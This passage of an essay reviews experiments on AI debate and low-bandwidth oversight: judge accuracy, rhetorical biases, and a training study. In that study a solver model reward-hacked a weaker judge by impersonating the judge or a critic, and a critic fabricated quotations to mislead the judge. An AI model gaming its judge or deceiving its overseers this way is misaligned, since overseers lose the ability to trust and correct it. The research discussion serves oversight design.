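In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time after a single adviser argued against it for a few rounds. This supports the worry about wide channels. But adding an opponent improved accuracy even though it widened the channel further, so the risk depends on who controls the channel as well as on its width.

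Still, Carro and colleagues' judges were only 8 percentage points more accurate than a coin toss after debate. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Individual judges who reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, though they made up only 28% of the sample. A confidence score adds only a little information to a one-bit verdict, but it helps identify which verdicts to trust.

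Letting judges talk to one another after the debate did not improve accuracy. Human judges went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Panels of three identical AI judges that had to reach a consensus fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, mostly because panels with a correct majority gave in to the member who was wrong. This resembles the spread of an attack that Saunders describes, except that nobody had planted the error.

An opponent doesn't protect judges from rhetoric either. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: anchoring the reader on an early claim, logical fallacies, professional jargon, or length. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The researchers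 had kept only tricks that fooled at least one AI judge. The opponent's speeches also didn't respond to the tricks, so a debater trained to expose them might reduce the effect.

### Debates with AI judges

People can't judge every debate needed to train a model, so developers would probably have a weaker AI judge most of them. The evidence that this works is mixed. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger judges already knew most of the answers, so they had less to gain than people did.

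*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain some of the variation. The study tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, where one model solved the problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided. Debate helped in three pairs, where the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising errors, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of rebuttal after the first critique made no measurable difference. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

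These studies used models that had not been trained to win debates. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind researchers trained a model to solve maths problems, with a weaker AI judge deciding whether each solution was right. Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. This is much like the attacks Christiano feared, except that the overseer was a program and the solver found the attack through trial and error.

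Adding a critic largely prevented this. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7% and lasted for much more of the training. But the critiques had to be short. In early tests without a word limit, they kept getting longer, and the critic won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words stopped this.

A narrower channel therefore protected the judge, but it sometimes left the critic too little space to explain a subtle error. The limit also didn't stop the critic from deceiving the judge. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations within its word limit and the judge often accepted them, although allowing the solver a rebuttal helped. Restricting the solver didn't work. When the researchers made it write numbered steps of limited length, its accuracy peaked lower than without the restriction and then dropped quickly.

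### Which channel is narrow?

These proposals all appeal to the benefits of a narrow channel, but they narrow different ones:

| | What is narrow | What stays wide |
|---|---|---|
| Low-bandwidth overseer | Everything the overseer sees | Material that overseers pass on unread |
| Low-bandwidth Oracle | What the AI can say | What people can learn from other sources |
| Debate in theory | The part of the debate that the judge reads | The debate itself |
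| Debate in experiments with people | The judge's verdict | The arguments |
| Word limits in debate training | What the critic can say | The solution under review |

The experiments with people provide little evidence about low-bandwidth overseers. Each debate in Carro and colleagues' study could run to 600 words, or about 3,000 bits at 1 bit per character, which is 30 times the amount Christiano considers unsafe. Even a 150-word critique contains about 750 bits. None of these studies tested whether a person who sees only 27 bits at a time is harder to mislead, or can still do useful work.

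None of the safety arguments justifies limiting what the overseer can say. An attack reaches overseers through what they see, so restricting them to a one-bit verdict doesn't protect them. The results on confidence suggest that overseers should be able to say more, for example that they are unsure or that both debaters are wrong.

Today, the most practical version is to limit the length of the agent's explanation and let the reviewer inspect the evidence. The agent might get 50 words to justify a refund, while the reviewer can open the order, the payment record and the refund policy. This makes persuasion harder without hiding the facts. It works less well if the evidence itself contains the attack, such as a customer's email written to deceive both the agent and the reviewer. A low-bandwidth overseer would have the clearest advantage in that case.
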